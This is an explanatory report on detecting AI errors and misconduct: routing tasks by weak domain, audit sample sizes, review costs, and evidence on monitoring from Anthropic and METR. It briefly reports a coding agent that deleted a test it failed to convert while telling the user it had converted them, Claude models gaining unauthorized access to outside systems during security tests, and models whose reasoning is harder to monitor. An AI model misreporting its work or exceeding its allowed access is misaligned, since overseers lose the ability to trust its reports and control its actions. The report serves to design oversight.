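The same rules apply to reports about conduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, but its summary for the user didn't. Comparing the test files before and after the session would reveal the deletion without relying on the agent's reasoning or summary.

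### Telling a model where it is weak

A simpler approach would be to tell the model its weak domains and let it decide when to ask for help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models from eight developers. It first measured each model's accuracy on 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. It counted a domain as weak if the model's accuracy there was below that model's median.

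The models then attempted 597 tasks as agents. Each task had two parts from different domains, and for each part the model could go ahead alone, use a tool or defer. All models got the same 297 tasks, and Wang matched the other 300 to each model's strong and weak domains. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempted alone and got wrong. The last two columns of the table are averages over 11 of the models:

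| What the model received | Confident failure rate | Parts it handled alone | Share of those it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Its own scores by domain | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| The scores and an instruction on how to act on them | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Routing enforced by a separate program | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

Giving models their scores did not detectably change the failure rate (p = 0.90). Adding the instruction reduced it somewhat (p = 0.0004), and taking the decision away from the model reduced it most (p < 0.0001). The first result fits Moon's finding that smaller models hardly responded to the stakes described in a prompt.

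Wang concludes that models partly know their limits but fail to act on that knowledge. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. Wang's main measure of self-knowledge is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets points on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely. That difference can't be negative, and it doesn't compare confidence with correctness. The models may have had little information about where they were weak until Wang provided it. Either way, they used the information poorly once they had it, which is a good reason to enforce the rules outside the model.

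### How much did the routing achieve?

Confident failures fell from 0.600 to 0.143, a reduction of 76%, but some of that reduction follows from how a confident failure is defined. A part of a task that the model escalates can't count as one, even if the person or tool that receives it gets it wrong, so a program that escalated everything would score 0.

In a separate comparison, Wang simulated a program that escalated every weak-domain part, 48.4% of all parts. Its confident failure rate was necessarily zero, because the measure counts only weak-domain failures. A confidence threshold that escalated the same number of parts left a rate of 31.7%. This comparison favours domain routing, because it ignores errors in strong domains, where the program checks nothing. But the confidence threshold was also little better than escalating the same number of parts at random. It cut weak-domain failures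 by 49.8%, compared with an expected 48.4% for random escalation.

The table of conditions can also be used to estimate how well the enforced routing chose which parts to escalate. Errors that the models made alone fell from 57% of all parts to 25%. If the program had escalated the same number of parts at random, the models would still have been right on about 36% of the parts they kept, and their errors would have made up about 29% of all parts. Most of the drop therefore came from letting the models do less on their own, and only four or five points came from choosing which parts to escalate. Wang reports that 38.7% of escalations were unnecessary.

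The benefit also depends on how often the people and tools that receive the escalated work are right. In one of Wang's tests, they were right only 50.2% of the time. Routing still raised the share of parts with a correct final answer from 37% to 47%, because the models would have been right on only about 30% of the escalated parts. If the recipients had been right 80% of the time, the share would have reached 62%.

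The size of the effect is uncertain. Under three definitions of a weak domain that Wang tried as a check, the failure rate fell by 53% to 61%. Failed connections to the models' servers also left 28% of the task parts without a result. Counting missing results as errors gives a reduction of about 56%, but under a moderate assumption about how the missing parts differ from the rest, the reduction could be between 12% and 78%. The failure rate without routing is also unstable. For Mistral Large, it was 0.907 in the main experiment but 0.260 when Wang reran 100 tasks with more randomness in the models' responses. Enforced routing still reduced failures in all five models that Wang reran, by 44% to 96%.

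### Tasks that mix domains

Routing by domain assumes that a task belongs to one domain, or that results from single domains carry over to combinations. Wang tested how well models predict their own success on combinations, using 112 tasks that covered all 28 pairs of the eight domains. Before each task, the model rated its confidence of getting it right from 0 to 100. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none got more than 54% of the tasks right.

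Wang also finds that the prediction error was 0.434 to 0.758 larger on mixed tasks than in a single domain. This difference is harder to interpret than the gap of at least 19 points between average confidence and accuracy, because if each task is scored once as right or wrong, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 50% is still off by 0.5 every time.

An oversight system can make a cautious estimate of its own. If a model is right with probability $a$ on one part of a task and $b$ on the other, the probability that it gets both right satisfies

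$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both right}) \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

If a model's self-reports are 85% accurate on each part of a two-part task, the probability that both reports are correct is between 70% and 85%, and about 72% if the errors are independent. Both domains would pass an 80% requirement, but a task that needs both might not. The system should use 70% until someone has tested the combination. Even that could be too high if combining the parts makes each harder.

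### The cost of auditing a domain

To find out whether its rules work, a developer can draw a random sample of the answers that the system accepted without review and have a reliable person check them. The missed-error rate is the share of these accepted answers that are wrong. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-r)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $r$, the developer needs a clean sample large enough to make this chance at most 5%:

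$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

| Limit on the missed-error rate | Clean cases needed in one domain | In 20 domains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 2% | 149 | 2,980 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

A limit of 1% requires about 300 cases per domain, or 6,000 in all. At ten minutes per case, the audit would take 1,000 hours.

These are minimum figures. A domain with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 clean cases. If the auditor finds one error, the sample has to grow to 473 cases with no further errors to support the same claim. The 95% confidence applies to each domain separately, so 95% confidence in all 20 claims at once requires 597 clean cases per domain. If auditors catch only 80% of errors, the original requirement of 299 clean cases rises to 373.

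A developer can't replace separate audits of each domain with one audit of all domains together, because a sample of 299 cases with no missed errors limits only the average missed-error rate. If one domain supplies 5% of the cases, it could have a missed-error rate of nearly 20% while the average stays below 1%. Auditing every combination of domains is also impractical, since 20 domains form 190 pairs, which would need almost 57,000 cases at 299 per pair, all without missed errors.

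An audit of 299 cases works well for problems as common as the misrepresentation Zhang found. If a problem occurs in 2% of cases, the audit would find about six instances and have less than a 1% chance of missing the problem entirely. The audit is useless for rare disasters, because bounding a rate below one in a million takes about three million cases without a failure. Protection against such events therefore has to come from measures such as access limits.

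The sample must also come from all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that left some out. During security tests, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems because a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated simulation to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. A fourth was in another set of transcripts with access that Anthropic had missed, so checking the first set more carefully could not have found it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million by signs such as web addresses, and had Claude review those. This wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

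### Where to audit first, and when to repeat it

A developer who can't afford a full audit everywhere can start where undetected errors could do the most harm. For a domain $d$, an upper estimate of that harm is

$$H_d = V_d\, u_d\, h_d,$$

where $V_d$ is the number of accepted answers, $u_d$ is the upper limit on the missed-error rate, and $h_d$ is the harm from one error. Suppose a hospital's system accepts 1,000 answers about drug doses and 20,000 appointment letters a month, and a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong letter. After 59 clean cases in each domain, both rates could still be as high as 5%. The possible harm is 1,000 × 0.05 × 100 = 5,000 units for doses and 20,000 × 0.05 × 1 = 1,000 for letters. The next audits should therefore go to doses, where another 240 clean cases would reduce the possible harm to 1,000.

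More harmful errors also call for a stricter limit, which requires a larger audit. To show that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is wrong, the hospital would have to check 2,995 answers and find no errors. That is every answer for three months, so full review is the sensible rule for a small, dangerous domain.

An audit applies to a particular model, prompt and set of tools, so updates can make it obsolete. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that passed an audit with the older model could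 miss more when the same monitor is used with the newer one.

With a new model every two months, full audits of 20 domains would take about 36,000 cases a year. A smaller plan is to check 59 cases per domain after each update, or 1,180 per update, and to keep stricter rules in place until the more harmful domains have reached their full samples. If a domain's missed-error rate has risen to 5% or more, the first 59 cases have at least a 95% chance of including a missed error.

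An audit can also become outdated when use changes within a domain. If medical questions shift from textbook facts to drug doses, the old medical audit no longer covers what people ask. A sudden change in the share of answers that pass a threshold is a warning sign that can be tracked without labelled answers.

### Is the extra checking worth it?

The earlier threshold example, with 900 tasks in domain A and 100 in domain B, can be used to compare the costs. Suppose reviewers correct every error they see and a missed error costs as much as five reviews:

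| Rule | Reviews | Missed errors | Total cost, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 130 | 650 |
| One threshold for both domains | 175 | 54 | 445 |
| Threshold in A, review all of B | 253 | 18 | 343 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Reviewing all of B takes 78 more reviews than the single threshold and prevents 36 errors, or about two reviews per error. Reviewing all of A as well would take another 747 reviews and prevent 18 more errors, or about 42 reviews per error. Reviewing everything is therefore a poor choice here, but it would be the best of the four rules if preventing an error were worth more than about 42 reviews.

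These figures assume that every task is assigned to the correct domain. If the router, the program that assigns domains, sends 10% of B's tasks to A and 5% of A's tasks to B, the total cost rises from 343 to 386, which is still less than with the single threshold. The cost could be higher if the resemblance to A that gets a B task misrouted also makes the model overconfident. If the model got all ten misrouted B tasks wrong and they all passed the threshold, the total cost would be 416.

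MIRROR doesn't measure this risk, because its tasks came with domain labels. Even those labels may be unreliable, since another model that checked the 297 shared tasks flagged 54 for manual review. A router should be able to output "unsure", which would send the task to the strictest rule that might apply. Audits should also include some tasks that the router assigns to safe domains, since its worst mistakes end up there.

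### Second models and weak signals

A second model costs less than a human reviewer, but it may miss the same errors as the first system. If the first system misses 10% of errors and the second misses 20%, together they miss 2% if their failures are independent. If the second misses everything that got past the first, they still miss 10%. A developer can't tell which case applies from the second model's overall score, and needs its detection rate on the errors that the first system let through, in each domain.

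Moran and Whiting found that models largely agree on which questions are hard, which is a reason to expect some overlap in the errors they miss. But the models made those judgments before attempting the questions, and a model might still spot a mistake in a finished answer. Choosing a model from another developer may help, though the 20 models in that study already came from several. Where possible, a check should use something other than a model's opinion, such as running the code or looking up the cited document.

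There is also a case against ignoring weak signals, since several of them can be useful together. If the signals are independent, follow bell curves of equal width and each have an AUROC of $A$, the best combination of $k$ signals has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(A)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Five signals with an AUROC of 0.65 would reach 0.81. If all five carry the same information, the combination stays at 0.65, so the gain depends on how different they are.

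A model's text can contain information that its self-assessment leaves out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on surface features of the reasoning that models wrote while judging whether they could answer a question. On three of six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the models' own yes-or-no judgments. A developer can test any weak signal the same way, by checking whether it improves predictions on new answers from the domain.

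Until a weak signal passes that test, a safe compromise is to let it add reviews but never cancel them. The system can then send low-confidence answers to a reviewer, but high-confidence answers still get any check they would otherwise have had. If the signal turns out to be inverted, this rule wastes some reviews but lets no additional errors through.

### Evidence about monitoring at Anthropic

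Outsiders usually have to judge a developer's monitoring from what the developer publishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) separates pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as a limitation that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Monitoring that works on average could miss these forms.

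METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reviewed the internal version of this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

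This is evidence that a public account can make monitoring look better than it is, even to a careful reader. It is weaker evidence that coverage is uneven, because a monitor that is worse than it appears could be worse for all kinds of misconduct or only for some. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, so they had no detection rates of their own to compare across tasks. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions didn't change.

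Anthropic is also developing monitors that read a model's internal activations, partly because it expects written reasoning to become less informative. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate internal activity into text, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This overall judgment leaves open whether they are moderately unreliable for every kind of misconduct or detect most kinds well and miss a few. They could have the second problem, like the probes that detected some lies well but ranked false denials of knowledge as more honest than true statements. An alarm from such a monitor is a good reason for an extra check, but the absence of an alarm isn't a good reason to skip one unless tests on each type of misconduct have ruled out this problem.
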